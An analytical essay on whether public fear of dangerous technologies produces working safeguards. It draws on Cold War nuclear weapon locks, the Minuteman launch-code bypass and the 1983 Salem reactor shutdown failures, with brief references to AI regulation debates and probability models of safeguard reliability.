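# Does widespread public fear of a technology reliably produce adequate safeguards?

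## The assumption that fear produces safeguards

Many of the most powerful technologies of the past century have frightened large numbers of people. Nuclear weapons and reactors are the best-known examples, and polls suggest that artificial intelligence (AI) is now another. Engineers, companies and governments respond to such fears with safeguards, which are devices, rules or procedures meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. A reactor has emergency cooling, an offshore oil well has valves that can seal it, and some AI companies have promised to pause work on a model that proves too dangerous.

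Many people assume that if the public fears a technology enough, someone will make it safe. If they are right, ordinary politics and markets will provide most of the control a dangerous technology needs. Otherwise, a worried public may believe that working safeguards exist when they don't.

### Who holds the assumption

The strongest form of the assumption holds that fear creates financial pressure as much as political pressure. Frightened voters punish politicians who do nothing. Frightened customers avoid products with a bad record, and insurers charge more to cover those products or refuse to cover them at all. An unsafe product then costs its maker more than a safe one, so a company that only wants to stay in business will pay for safeguards, even if nobody involved is especially virtuous or far-sighted.

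*Cycles in environmental policy* (2020) quotes the energy economist Mark Jaccard's account of how politics turns public concern into safeguards. Scientists raise an alarm, and the companies responsible deny the threat or balk at the cost. Eventually "enough public concern prompts politicians to act". They set tougher standards, which force a change of technology, and the threat shrinks.

For AI, the closest thing to a full defence is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect market forces to keep people in control of AI, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense." Their main evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as the most cautious of four large companies, did best, and they think safety helped cause its success. Cruise was more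 aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, with a "notoriously lax safety culture", had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla's outcome was still uncertain when they wrote.

Four companies in one industry is a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, citing steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation. In those industries, buyers and workers could not easily judge how safe a product or workplace was, so companies could make other people bear the consequences of accidents until regulators stopped them. Social media is their modern exception, because harms are hard to trace to a particular product and regulators moved slowly. They also leave military AI out of their argument and acknowledge that a very large company "might take down civilization with it" before its carelessness puts it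 out of business.

Without those exceptions, the claim is narrower and more plausible. Safety is profitable when harm appears quickly, people can trace it to a company, and that company bears the cost. A car crash meets all three conditions. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, meet them much less clearly, because some of their riskiest work can happen before any customer uses the model.

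Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, reaches a similar conclusion by considering politics. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, he objects to stories in which humanity is "asleep at the wheel" while AI becomes dangerous. He thinks that substantial regulation "will likely occur by default", but he does not claim that it will be good regardless of what people do. He advises activists to focus on making it thoughtful and well-targeted.

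### Too much protection, or protection on paper

Other writers accept that fear produces regulation and regard that as the problem. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he finds it difficult to name a single technology that society clearly underregulates, and he expects rules on AI to overshoot. Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, makes a more detailed argument in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*. He describes a cycle in which fear of a new tool climbs, peaks, and fades once people have used it for a while. His examples are printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. Newspapers of the 1920s blamed jazz for murder and suicide, and in 1927 a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady advised legislators to delay any rules aimed directly at generative AI until the panic passed.

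In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis likewise calls fear of AI the latest in a series of mistaken panics and warns that "exaggerated fear can lead to bad policy". But he makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he accepts could have destroyed whole societies. That exception matters because Grady's examples come from the creative industries, where the predicted harm was mostly moral decline and lost work for musicians. They are weak evidence about technologies that can kill many people quickly.

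There is better evidence that fear is a poor guide to the size of a risk. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports two experiments. In one, the researchers vividly described the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water and asked people what they would pay to remove it. People gave about the same answers when the risk was ten times larger. In the other, people said how much they would want to be paid to accept a painful but harmless electric shock, and the amount hardly depended on whether the chance of the shock was 1% or 100%. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments under public pressure neglect probability in the same way. If so, a frightened public may get heavy protection against a small danger, with no reason to expect proportionate protection against a large one.

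A third view is that fear produces protection mainly on paper. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up*, an article on the American ecology movement of the 1970s, complained that officials often set pollution standards in secret meetings and in line with what industry wanted. It said compliance was "often voluntary, which is to say there is no compliance." This view is compatible with the complaint about overregulation, because a country can have many expensive rules and still lack the safeguard that would prevent an accident.

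### Four links

These disagreements are easier to follow if one splits the assumption into the steps it needs:

1. Fear leads people to press for protection.
2. The pressure gets a safeguard installed.
3. The safeguard stays in service, that is, installed, switched on and able to act, for as long as the danger lasts.
4. When a demand comes (the engineering term for an occasion on which a safeguard is needed), the safeguard acts, or people use it, in time.

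Barnett and Grady worry that the first two links work too well. The complaint about voluntary standards is that the third link failed, because the rule existed but had no effect.

All four links have to hold, so their probabilities multiply. Write *p*₁ for the chance that fear leads to pressure, *p*₂ for the chance that pressure leads to installation once there is pressure, and so on, each conditional on the links before it. The chance that fear ends in a safeguard that works is then

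*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄.

If each link holds 90% of the time, two links together hold 81% of the time, three 73%, and all four about 66%. A technology that people fear would then lack working protection about one time in three when it is needed. To reach 90% overall, each link would have to hold about 97.4% of the time. A single weak link also lowers the overall rate sharply. With three links at 99% and one at 50%, all four hold about 49% of the time.

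Nobody has measured these probabilities, and the 90% is only an illustration. Fear acts most directly on the first two links. If the public became so frightened that both were certain, the total in the example would rise from 66% to 81%. More fear could not raise it further unless it also kept equipment in repair and made operators act promptly. A similar limit applies for any figure below 100%.

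The product covers only protection that results from public fear, but engineers sometimes install safeguards without public demand. A technology can also have more than one safeguard. If two fully independent chains each had a 66% chance of working, there would be an 88% chance that at least one works. Real safeguards tend to share causes, though. If both chains depend on the same public pressure arising, the chance falls to 83%, and a shared maintenance budget would lower it further.

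### What research says about the first two links

Public fear of a technology does not match the number of deaths it causes. According to a 2013 summary on the public-health blog The Pump Handle, the psychologist Paul Slovic's 1987 review of the research found that people are least willing to tolerate risks that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and fatal, or that endanger one group while another benefits. Nuclear weapons and nuclear power score high on all of these traits. People also dislike risks that are new, poorly understood and slow to show their harm, as they often believe chemical technologies to be. The higher a hazard scores, the more people want it strictly regulated. Public demand for regulation is therefore strong for some technologies and may be weak for a familiar one that kills steadily. Worries about advanced AI fit both sets of traits rather well.

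Public fear can reinforce itself. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. They add that some people adopt a belief because others seem to hold it and may know more, while others repeat it to avoid disapproval. Each person who repeats the belief makes the danger easier to call to mind, which persuades more people. Kuran and Sunstein call this process an availability cascade and the activists who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

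Kuran and Sunstein's main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, that stood beside more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. Local newspapers took up residents' worries in the late 1970s. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organised her neighbours and kept the story on national television. New York's health commissioner declared an emergency in August 1978, and President Carter soon did the same. By 1980 polls showed that 80% of Americans favoured prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites, and Congress passed the Superfund law, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. The Environmental Protection Agency had begun drafting such a law before Love Canal made headlines, but Kuran and Sunstein judge the publicity crucial to its passage.

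The federal statute came only a few years after the first alarm, so the first two links can plainly hold. Gibbs drew a lesson close to the assumption, that "government will protect you from such poisoning only when you force it to". Kuran and Sunstein grant that campaigns of this kind often do good by rousing an apathetic public, but they object that a false alarm can drive the process just as well as a true one. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites, yet when they wrote in 1999, it remained unproven that the contamination at Love Canal had ever put anyone at significant risk.

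Public alarm does not last. The economist Anthony Downs described its course in a 1972 article, *Up and Down with Ecology*, from which *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints long passages. Experts may already be alarmed before the public notices a problem. Then a dramatic event makes the public suddenly concerned and very confident that society can fix the problem quickly. People gradually learn what a solution would cost and that they would bear part of the cost. Some get discouraged, some prefer not to think about it and some get bored. Interest declines and a new problem takes over. The old one, still largely unresolved, gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

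Downs was less gloomy about what the episode leaves behind. He wrote that agencies and programmes that governments create at the height of concern "almost always persist" and often have some effect, though perhaps with less money than the problem needs. The political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood checked this against records in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished one of its own organisations, and compared the dates with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve policy areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four more it peaked in the decade after. Activity then fell but stayed above its earlier level.

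That is decent support for the second link, with limits. The data are grouped by decade, so when both peaks fall in the same decade, we cannot tell which came first. The fit was looser for new organisations. In three of the twelve areas, their founding peaked in the decade before public concern did. Peters and Hogwood also acknowledge that a reorganisation can change an organisation's structure without changing its work. Above all, they counted organisations, so their data do not cover the third link, such as whether an inspector from one of those organisations ever opened a panel and found a dead battery.

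Downs's cycle suggests a reason to doubt the third link. A safeguard may have to stay in service for forty years, while intense public interest in it may last only two or three. Even if the public stays frightened, people outside a reactor cannot see whether a valve inside is open. For most of its life, a safeguard depends on the people whose job is to maintain it when nobody else is paying attention.

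### How safeguards fail

The claim under test is that widespread fear *reliably* produces *adequate* safeguards. Fear produces safeguards reliably if protection follows in the great majority of cases, across different kinds of technology, without depending on lucky timing or an unusually stubborn official. Two times in three would be a poor rate for accidents that can kill thousands. A safeguard is adequate if it is in service when it is needed and acts early enough to prevent the accident or keep the harm small. A law alone does not meet that standard, and neither does a clean record if the safeguard has never been needed.

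A safeguard can fall short in at least six ways, and an ordinary building with a fire risk has room for all of them.

- It is absent. The owner never installed sprinklers.
- Someone bypasses it, leaving it in place but arranging things so that it does not act. The fire door is there, with a chair holding it open.
- Someone switches it off. A plumber shuts the sprinkler valve for a repair and forgets to reopen it.
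- It decays. The alarm's battery has run down, and nobody knows, because nobody has carried out a proof test, a deliberate trial to find hidden faults before a demand.
- Nobody has practised using it. The equipment works, but the staff have never held a drill and do not know who gives the order to leave.
- People use it too late. The order comes when smoke has already filled the stairs.

If a safeguard is missing, the first or second link broke. A bypass, a closed valve or a dead battery breaks the third link, and lack of practice or delay breaks the fourth. An inspector who checks only whether the building has a fire door, sprinklers and an alarm will catch a missing safeguard but may miss the other five failures.

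People usually bypass a safeguard or switch it off for ordinary reasons, such as too many false alarms or slower work. Companies also face competitive pressure, because they expect to lose out if they accept delays or costs that their rivals do not. This pressure most affects override mechanisms, which let people stop a system or take over from it while it runs, because using one means accepting a delay.

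Examples of failed safeguards do not show that fear achieves nothing. Investigators write long reports about disasters, and in nearly every disaster some safeguard failed. Suppose safeguards are needed 1,000 times and prevent an accident 950 times. Someone who studies only the 50 accidents will find a failure rate of 100%, when the true rate is 5%. It is also a mistake to count every quiet year as proof of good protection, because the safeguard may not have been needed.

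A fair test therefore has to include technologies where fear led to protection that worked, and ask the same questions about them as about the disasters: what people feared, what safeguard was present, whether it was in service and had been tested, and what happened when it was needed. Successes are harder to find. Jaccard remarks in *Cycles in environmental policy* that once a threat has receded, "almost no one can say what technologies and what policies were involved."

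## Locks on American nuclear weapons

Around 1960 the United States kept many nuclear weapons in the countries of its North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) allies, some of them ready to fire at short notice. An officer who fired one without orders, or a group that seized one, could have started a war. To prevent this, the government chose a coded lock called a permissive action link. The lock is a type of interlock, a device that physically or electrically prevents a dangerous action unless set conditions are met. In this case, someone must enter the correct code.

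### Public fear and a private worry

Ordinary people in these years thought nuclear war could really happen. In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked on television for money for fallout shelters. But people seem to have feared mainly a Soviet attack, and this fear did not lead governments to ask how their own side looked after its weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*, fear of Soviet military power peaked in the 1950s. Italy and West Germany accepted American nuclear weapons without asking when or how the United States might use them.

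A few members of Congress had a more specific worry, that someone might seize American weapons kept on allied bases. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, the chairman, Chet Holifield, described what members had found on a tour of NATO bases late in 1960. American law required the United States to keep possession of its weapons, but on some bases Holifield had seen "just a token custody". Allied aircraft sat on runways with American bombs aboard. Harold Agnew, a physicist who advised the committee, suggested an electronic device with a master control held by Americans, in case of a seizure or what Holifield called "a Colonel's Revolt". Gunmen had recently put seven bullets through the car of the French president, Charles de Gaulle, and Holifield did not know who might take power in France after de Gaulle.

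Very little of this reached the public. James Ramey, who had run the committee's staff, describes an exception in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*. In February 1960 a New York newspaper reported on a closed session about custody the morning after it took place. The president had to discuss the subject that morning, and the committee's then chairman issued a restrained statement in the afternoon. By 1962 Holifield could assure the military that the committee had handled the question of locks "on a completely secret basis".

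### What Kennedy ordered

Kennedy had his own doubts about control of the weapons, and in August 1961 he asked his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, for urgent work on it, according to archivists' notes reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. Issued on 6 June, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held them. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had offered him five programmes. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and some allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy picked the largest, which Wiesner expected to take until August 1964. The order did not cover weapons based in the United States or the Minuteman, the missile that became the backbone of the American force.

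The type of lock depended on the weapon. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles got an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon inoperable until it received a preset number. On bombs that were hard to refit quickly, technicians would put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to work. Troops would keep the plugs for short-range missiles and artillery shells in safes that could destroy their contents. Nobody yet had a lock for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile whose small size presented a special problem.

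Later designs are much harder to defeat. One weapons designer compared bypassing such a lock to "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, a 2004 talk by the computer-security researcher Steven Bellovin, describes these locks using public documents. Their internal design is secret, and Bellovin concedes that he knows nothing definite about it. The lock sits inside the weapon's tamper-resistant skin and probably works by interrupting the high-voltage supply to the detonators. Entering too many wrong codes permanently disables the weapon.

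This kind of lock stops only people who do not have the combination, and the order did not settle who would have it. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold it, down to the American officer guarding the weapon. Giving it to that officer would keep the weapon as ready to fire as before, and would prevent an allied colonel, but not the American officer, from firing it.

Both the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and the generals wanted to limit the locks to weapons in Europe. Holifield thought locks on weapons wholly in American hands would cause needless delay. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that the United States could be "disarmed in effect" by a device introduced in a hurry. If an explosion destroyed a headquarters or the radios failed, he argued, troops would have weapons they could not use. His concern about communications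 was reasonable, since Holifield had found that one base's link to NATO's commander in Paris ran over commercial and local telephone lines.

### Eight zeros

Minuteman missiles entered service in late 1962, and the force grew to 1,000. They stood in silos in the American interior, and two-person crews monitored them from underground launch control centres. To fire a missile, the crew first had to enable it, which made it ready to accept a launch command, and then turn their keys to send that command.

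Bruce Blair, who served on these crews in the early 1970s and later became a leading scholar of nuclear command, asked McNamara about the Minuteman locks in January 2004. McNamara replied that he had personally seen to their installation and thought them essential. *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) reports that Blair then told him that the Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles, had set every lock to 00000000 and that every crew knew it. McNamara said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

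The story spread widely in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. The military replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM", meaning a Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). According to Commonplace Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), the Air Force also said that a launch takes two separate processes, first enabling the missile and then commanding it to launch from two different control centres, with codes that the centres do not store.

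Blair (2015) answered with documents:

- The crew manual in force in June 1973 has a picture of the enable panel with its eight thumbwheels at zero. The text gives 00000000 as their setting "under normal conditions". In the launch checklist, a crew member turns a switch to "enable". No step mentions an unlock code or tells anyone to dial one in.
- The manual of March 1978 describes a different panel. Its checklist has a new step, 16A, in which a crew member inserts an unlock code before turning the switch.
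- The Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977 explains the change. The command needed to end each control centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code" from the centre. From then on the code would arrive with the order to fire.

The official history is the most damaging of these because it records that the command removed the code from the control centres, so the code must have been there. Until 1977, a Minuteman crew had everything it needed to enable its missiles without waiting for anyone to send the code.

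It is less certain that the eight zeros were the code. "Under normal conditions" might describe only where the wheels rested in peacetime, and the manual says that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. The Air Force's sentence could therefore be literally true if the equipment held some other number. Blair, however, recalls that the missiles would reject a launch command unless the wheels stood at zero, and that the checklist told crews to make sure they did. The passages he quotes from the manual do not include that instruction, so this detail depends on his memory and that of other former crew members. Under either account a crew could enable the missiles by turning a switch, so the uncertainty hardly affects the judgement on the safeguard. The Air Force's description of codes that the centres do not store matches the equipment installed in 1977, not the panel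 that Blair used.

Bellovin raised a different objection in a message to a cryptography mailing list, *The secret code is 00000000* (2004). He pointed out that a permissive action link is part of the bomb, whereas the Minuteman panel, which he calls a "use control system", controlled the missile. A thief who removed a warhead from a Minuteman would have bypassed the panel, but not a lock inside the warhead. Bellovin did accept that the code was all zeros, and was not particularly surprised by it.

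He also argued, too strongly, that permissive action links had "nothing to do with our own launch officers" and were meant for weapons that an enemy or an ally might seize. Wiesner's memorandum to Kennedy lists protection against "an individual psychotic" and against unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces" among the possible aims. But Bellovin is right that Kennedy's order gave the Strategic Air Command no instruction about Minuteman. As late as August 1963, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on such locks until a feasibility study was ready. McNamara evidently believed that the missiles then got a working lock, but the panel, though present, was not in service.

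A missile crew could not normally start a war on its own. Two people had to turn keys together, and usually a second crew in another centre had to do the same. *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, describes the exception. One crew's launch command would fire a squadron's fifty missiles after a delay of at least thirty minutes, unless one of the other four crews vetoed it. This safeguard assumed that the other crews were awake and willing to object.

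### Speed against restraint

The Strategic Air Command wanted the code in the control centre because a lock that prevents an unauthorised launch can also prevent one the president has ordered. During the Cold War, officers thought a blocked order was more likely than an unauthorised launch. Soviet submarines off the American coast could have hit Washington about six minutes after firing, and secret studies found that a small number of weapons could kill the country's leaders and cut their links to the missiles. If the unlock code were kept only at headquarters, it might be lost in such an attack, and a thousand working missiles could not be launched. This weakness might tempt the Soviet Union to strike first.

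This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the people with the weapons would never misuse them, and not everyone in the Air Force was sure of that. Bellovin quotes a former subordinate of General Thomas Power, who ran the Strategic Air Command from 1957 to 1964: "I used to worry that General Power was not stable." The same officer said that, before the locks, Power could have launched the force under certain conditions.

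Commanders could have compromised by sending unlock codes to several headquarters, some of them in aircraft, so that no single strike would destroy them all. That would have cost money and made a launch somewhat less certain. Putting the code on the panel cost nothing, but it removed all the protection, because a crew that had the code did not need to guess it from 100 million possible eight-digit combinations.

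The conflict between preventing unauthorized launches and launching quickly continued after the Cold War. In the 1990s, Blair writes, Pentagon investigators found that hackers could have taken over a radio transmitter that carried launch orders to submarines. The Navy changed its procedures so that submarine crews would not immediately obey an unexpected launch order. The Air Force's Minuteman crews did not get the same change, because their missiles might be destroyed if they delayed during a surprise attack.

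### Why nobody checked

Secrecy kept all of this from voters and some of it from parts of the government. An internal State Department memorandum argued for sending one of the department's officers to NATO weapon sites so that it could "ask Defense intelligent questions" about custody. Holifield told Lemnitzer in the closed session that most of Congress wrongly believed the military was obeying the law on possession. His committee knew that it was not and had kept quiet.

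In 1962 the Air Force asserted that Minuteman was perfectly safe, but the crew manual of the same year, which Blair quotes, warned of an alarm that meant about half the conditions for a launch were already met, so that "a single error or additional malfunction" could begin a countdown. Crews were to recalibrate the missile at once, which would hold it for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the only idea was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. Schlosser later used freedom-of-information requests to obtain a list of at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Thirty-two of the incidents were serious accidents.

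Secrecy only partly explains McNamara's ignorance. He had every clearance he needed. Thousands of junior officers knew how the panel was set, and according to Blair, the 1973 manual that pictured it was unclassified. Anyone who had visited a control centre and asked a crew to go through the launch steps would have noticed that no code came from outside. McNamara seems to have taken installation as proof that the lock worked. Secrecy excluded reporters, independent engineers and hostile members of Congress who might have corrected him, so the only people left who could check were in the organisation that had wanted to bypass the lock.

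### What changed in 1977

Blair at first thought he had helped get the locks activated. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he warned it, first by letter and then through members of Congress, that terrorists might seize a control centre. In 1977 he and Garry Brewer published an article making this case, and the locks came into use that year. Bellovin also credited the article.

By 2015 Blair had the Strategic Air Command's official history, and he gave a more mundane explanation, that the command wanted to save money on crews. Its Rivet Save programme cut the number of crews by a third, according to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting*, and let one crew member sleep during a shift. That undermined the rule that two people must always watch each other near nuclear weapons. Blair says crews had been breaking the rule for years by napping, but now the command proposed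 to allow it officially. To prevent the officer who stayed awake from making an unauthorised launch, the command removed the code from the room.

The official history gives sleeping crews as the reason for the new panels, and the dates fit. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* records that crews at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota moved to a single 24-hour shift in July 1977. Before that, a former officer recalled, they worked eight-hour stretches underground and were not supposed to sleep there. Blair's letters may have helped, but replacing equipment across the whole force must have taken planning that began before his article appeared.

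The new arrangement lasted. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Peace Through Deterrence’ in Underground Bunkers* reported that by July 1988 crews had to dial a 16-digit enabling code that only the president or a successor could supply. Technicians now travel to the missile sites to change the launch codes, which takes up to 20 hours per site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Minot Airmen Update ICBM Launch Codes*.

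### Weapons that waited longer

Installing the locks in Europe took longer than Wiesner had hoped. In March 1963 the US National Security Council was still trying to speed up the programme with its *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), so some popular accounts cannot be right that the job was finished by September 1962, three months after the order. A later order, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *National Security Action Memoranda (NSAMs)*, set deployment limits up to the 1969 financial year. It required locks on all weapons in NATO Europe and asked for them "as soon as possible" at other forward sites.

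According to Bellovin, some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, twelve years after Kennedy's order. That year, one of the two countries' army and air force apparently confronted each other over American nuclear weapons. If so, the incident was very close to the colonels' revolt that Holifield had feared. Half of the locks were still mechanical combination locks in 1981. Missiles on submarines got a use control system only by 1997.

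The locks may well work, but there is no public record of one stopping anyone who tried to fire an American weapon. There is also no public record of anyone exploiting the open Minuteman panels.

### Who produced the locks

The third of the four links between fear and working protection clearly failed on Minuteman. McNamara believed he had gotten a safeguard installed, but its operators bypassed it. In Europe the second link worked, though slowly, and the locks eventually restricted who could fire a weapon.

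Public fear explains little of either outcome. Agnew, a handful of legislators, Wiesner and Kennedy pushed for the locks, mostly in private. Fear of nuclear war may have made them take the subject more seriously, and the 1960 leak must have reminded them that voters could find out. But the public had never heard of the locks, so it could not demand them. Fear of the Soviet Union also worked against locks, since it was the best argument for missiles that could be launched without delay.

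Military self-interest explains the use of locks better than public fear does. Generals resisted locks on weapons in Europe until they saw that locked weapons could be placed closer to the front line with less risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The Strategic Air Command left the Minuteman launch panels unlocked as long as a working code would only delay a launch, and locked them when it wanted to run the force with fewer people.

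## Emergency systems at nuclear power plants

Few Americans had heard of the locks on nuclear weapons, but almost everyone knew about nuclear power plants, and many feared them. In surveys described in Slovic's 1987 review, college students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, ahead of handguns and smoking. Experts on risk ranked it twentieth. In CBS News and New York Times polls, support for building more plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

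People feared that a damaged reactor would release radiation, which a plant's emergency systems are meant to prevent. American plants had a civilian regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inspected them and published much of what it found, so secrecy is a weaker explanation for failed safeguards at nuclear plants than for failed safeguards on missiles.

### Two failed shutdowns at Salem

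In most reactor emergencies, the first step is to stop the chain reaction by dropping neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. Engineers call this a scram or a trip. The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* describes how it worked at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey. Electric power flowing through two circuit breakers in series held the rods up. If either breaker opened, the power stopped and the rods fell.

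Each breaker had two parts that could open it. The automatic system was connected to only one, the undervoltage trip attachment, which moved a lever to push the breaker open when the system cut its current. The manual switch in the control room cut that current too, and also sent current to the second part, the shunt trip, which opened the breaker independently.

On 22 February 1983, while the reactor was starting up and at about 20% power, an electrical fault disrupted the flow of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The water level fell and the automatic system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. By luck, the control room supervisor had anticipated the problem and ordered a manual shutdown at about the same moment. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back on, but the reactor shut down 3.6 seconds after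 the automatic signal.

Nobody noticed that the automatic shutdown had failed. The plant's computer had printed a list of events with their times, but the NRC (1983) later told Senator Joseph Biden that staff had used it only to check the order of events. Because the automatic signal came before the shutdown, they assumed that it had caused the shutdown. A manager approved a restart the next day, and the reactor ran until 25 February without a working automatic shutdown.

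That day, at 12% power, the water level in a steam generator fell again and both breakers stuck again. This time nobody had already ordered a shutdown, and the operators took about 25 seconds to perform one. According to *Salem Restart Evaluation*, the NRC staff's report on the plant (Dircks, 1983), they spent those seconds checking other instruments because they distrusted the alarm panel after trouble with neighbouring panels. The operators whom the NRC interviewed could not say whether a red light on one panel meant that the system had signalled for a shutdown or completed one. They took about thirty minutes to recognise that the automatic system had failed. An NRC team arrived on 26 February, and its questions led the plant staff to reread the printout from the 22nd and discover the first failure.

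Neither event damaged the reactor, largely because it was running at low power. The NRC calculated that if the reactor had been at full power and had lost the water supply to its steam generators, operators would have had a little over a minute to shut it down before the pressure rose far above normal. After about a minute and a half, the pressure could have passed a limit beyond which it might permanently deform valves needed for emergency cooling. A response in 25 seconds would have been fast enough, but it would have depended on operators who did not yet know that the automatic system had failed.

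The manual switch was an override mechanism, and it worked both times because it could use the shunt trip. The two breakers offered much less protection than one would expect from a pair, because both depended on the same kind of attachment, which the same staff had neglected in the same way.

### Why both breakers stuck

The NRC staff blamed wear, made worse by poor maintenance and a lack of lubrication. They could not prove the exact mechanism, because someone had apparently lubricated the failed parts soon after the event, and the parts then worked every time. According to Dircks, the plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them.

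There had been warnings at Salem's other reactor, Unit 2. A breaker failed there during a test in August 1982, and another failed when it was actually needed on 6 January 1983, although its partner opened and the reactor shut down. The plant then had all the Unit 1 attachments cleaned and lubricated while a representative of Westinghouse, their manufacturer, watched. But the plant's managers did not know that Westinghouse had issued special maintenance instructions in 1974, and according to one NRC commissioner, neither did the representative.

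An incomplete equipment list made this mistake harder to catch. Staff consulted the plant's master list to decide whether a job needed a quality check, but the breakers, whose only purpose was to shut down the reactor, were missing from it. The person who prepared the January work order should then have asked the engineering department, but instead marked the job as unrelated to safety, so the breakers were treated as ordinary electrical equipment.

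An NRC task force looked for the same weaknesses elsewhere and published its findings as NUREG-1000. Its members summarised them for the ACRS (1983), a committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety. Many plants had trouble keeping up with repairs and gave preventive maintenance second priority, or did none. Few reviewed a shutdown thoroughly before restarting. Salem's written quality programme was adequate, but staff had not carried it out. The task force compared the plant's management to that of Three Mile Island before its accident.

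The task force also found that nobody had ever established how reliable the undervoltage attachment was. Manufacturers pointed to long use of their breakers outside the nuclear industry, but that experience was mostly with the shunt trip, which the automatic system at Salem did not use. In March 1983, after the Salem failures, owners also reported breaker failures at San Onofre in California, according to the NRC's *Failures of the Undervoltage Trip Function of Reactor Trip System Breakers* (1983).

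The NRC proposed fining Salem's owner $850,000, the largest fine up to that time according to the Union of Concerned Scientists article *Fission Stories #106*. The NRC let the plant restart once the owner had replaced the attachments and agreed to new tests and training. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky disagreed. He thought the staff's case for restarting had left out some of the most important violations.

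In July 1983 the NRC sent every plant the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a foreseeable disturbance in which the reactor fails to shut down. As the NRC's *Issue 75* records, owners had to:

- investigate each unplanned shutdown before restarting
- classify their safety equipment correctly and keep up with manufacturers' instructions
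- test equipment after maintenance
- make the shutdown system itself more reliable.

The last of these included connecting the automatic system to the shunt trip at Westinghouse plants. If that connection had existed at Salem, the shutdowns would probably have worked.

Salem's operators also got new instructions to press the manual switch as soon as they saw a demand for a shutdown, without first checking whether the automatic system had acted. E. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, called this dangerous because a quick manual shutdown could hide a failure of the automatic one. His objection was fair, since Salem had missed the first failure that way. The NRC staff replied that nobody should troubleshoot while a reactor is still running. They were probably right that the shutdown should come first, but this means relying heavily on the review afterwards to find any automatic failure.

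### How often to test a safeguard

Proof tests limit how long a fault such as a dead battery can stay hidden, and one can calculate how much they help.

Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, and staff test the safeguard every *T* years and repair whatever they find. The chance that the safeguard has failed by time *t* after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). A demand could come at any point in the interval, so the useful figure is the average of this chance from 0 to *T*. Engineers call it the average unavailability:

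*U* = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT).

When λT is small, *U* is close to λT/2, because the chance of a fault during the interval is about λT and a fault lasts for half the interval on average.

If a safeguard fails at a rate of 2% a year and staff test it every year, it is unavailable about 1% of the time. If nobody tests it for 40 years, it is unavailable 31% of the time on average, and the chance that it has failed by the end of that period is 55%.

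Adding a second safeguard helps much less if nobody tests either one. If two safeguards fail independently, each at a rate of 2% a year, and both are tested yearly, they are out of action together about 0.013% of the time, some 75 times less often than one alone. If neither is tested for 40 years, they are out of action together 12% of the time over that period, more than a third as often as one alone.

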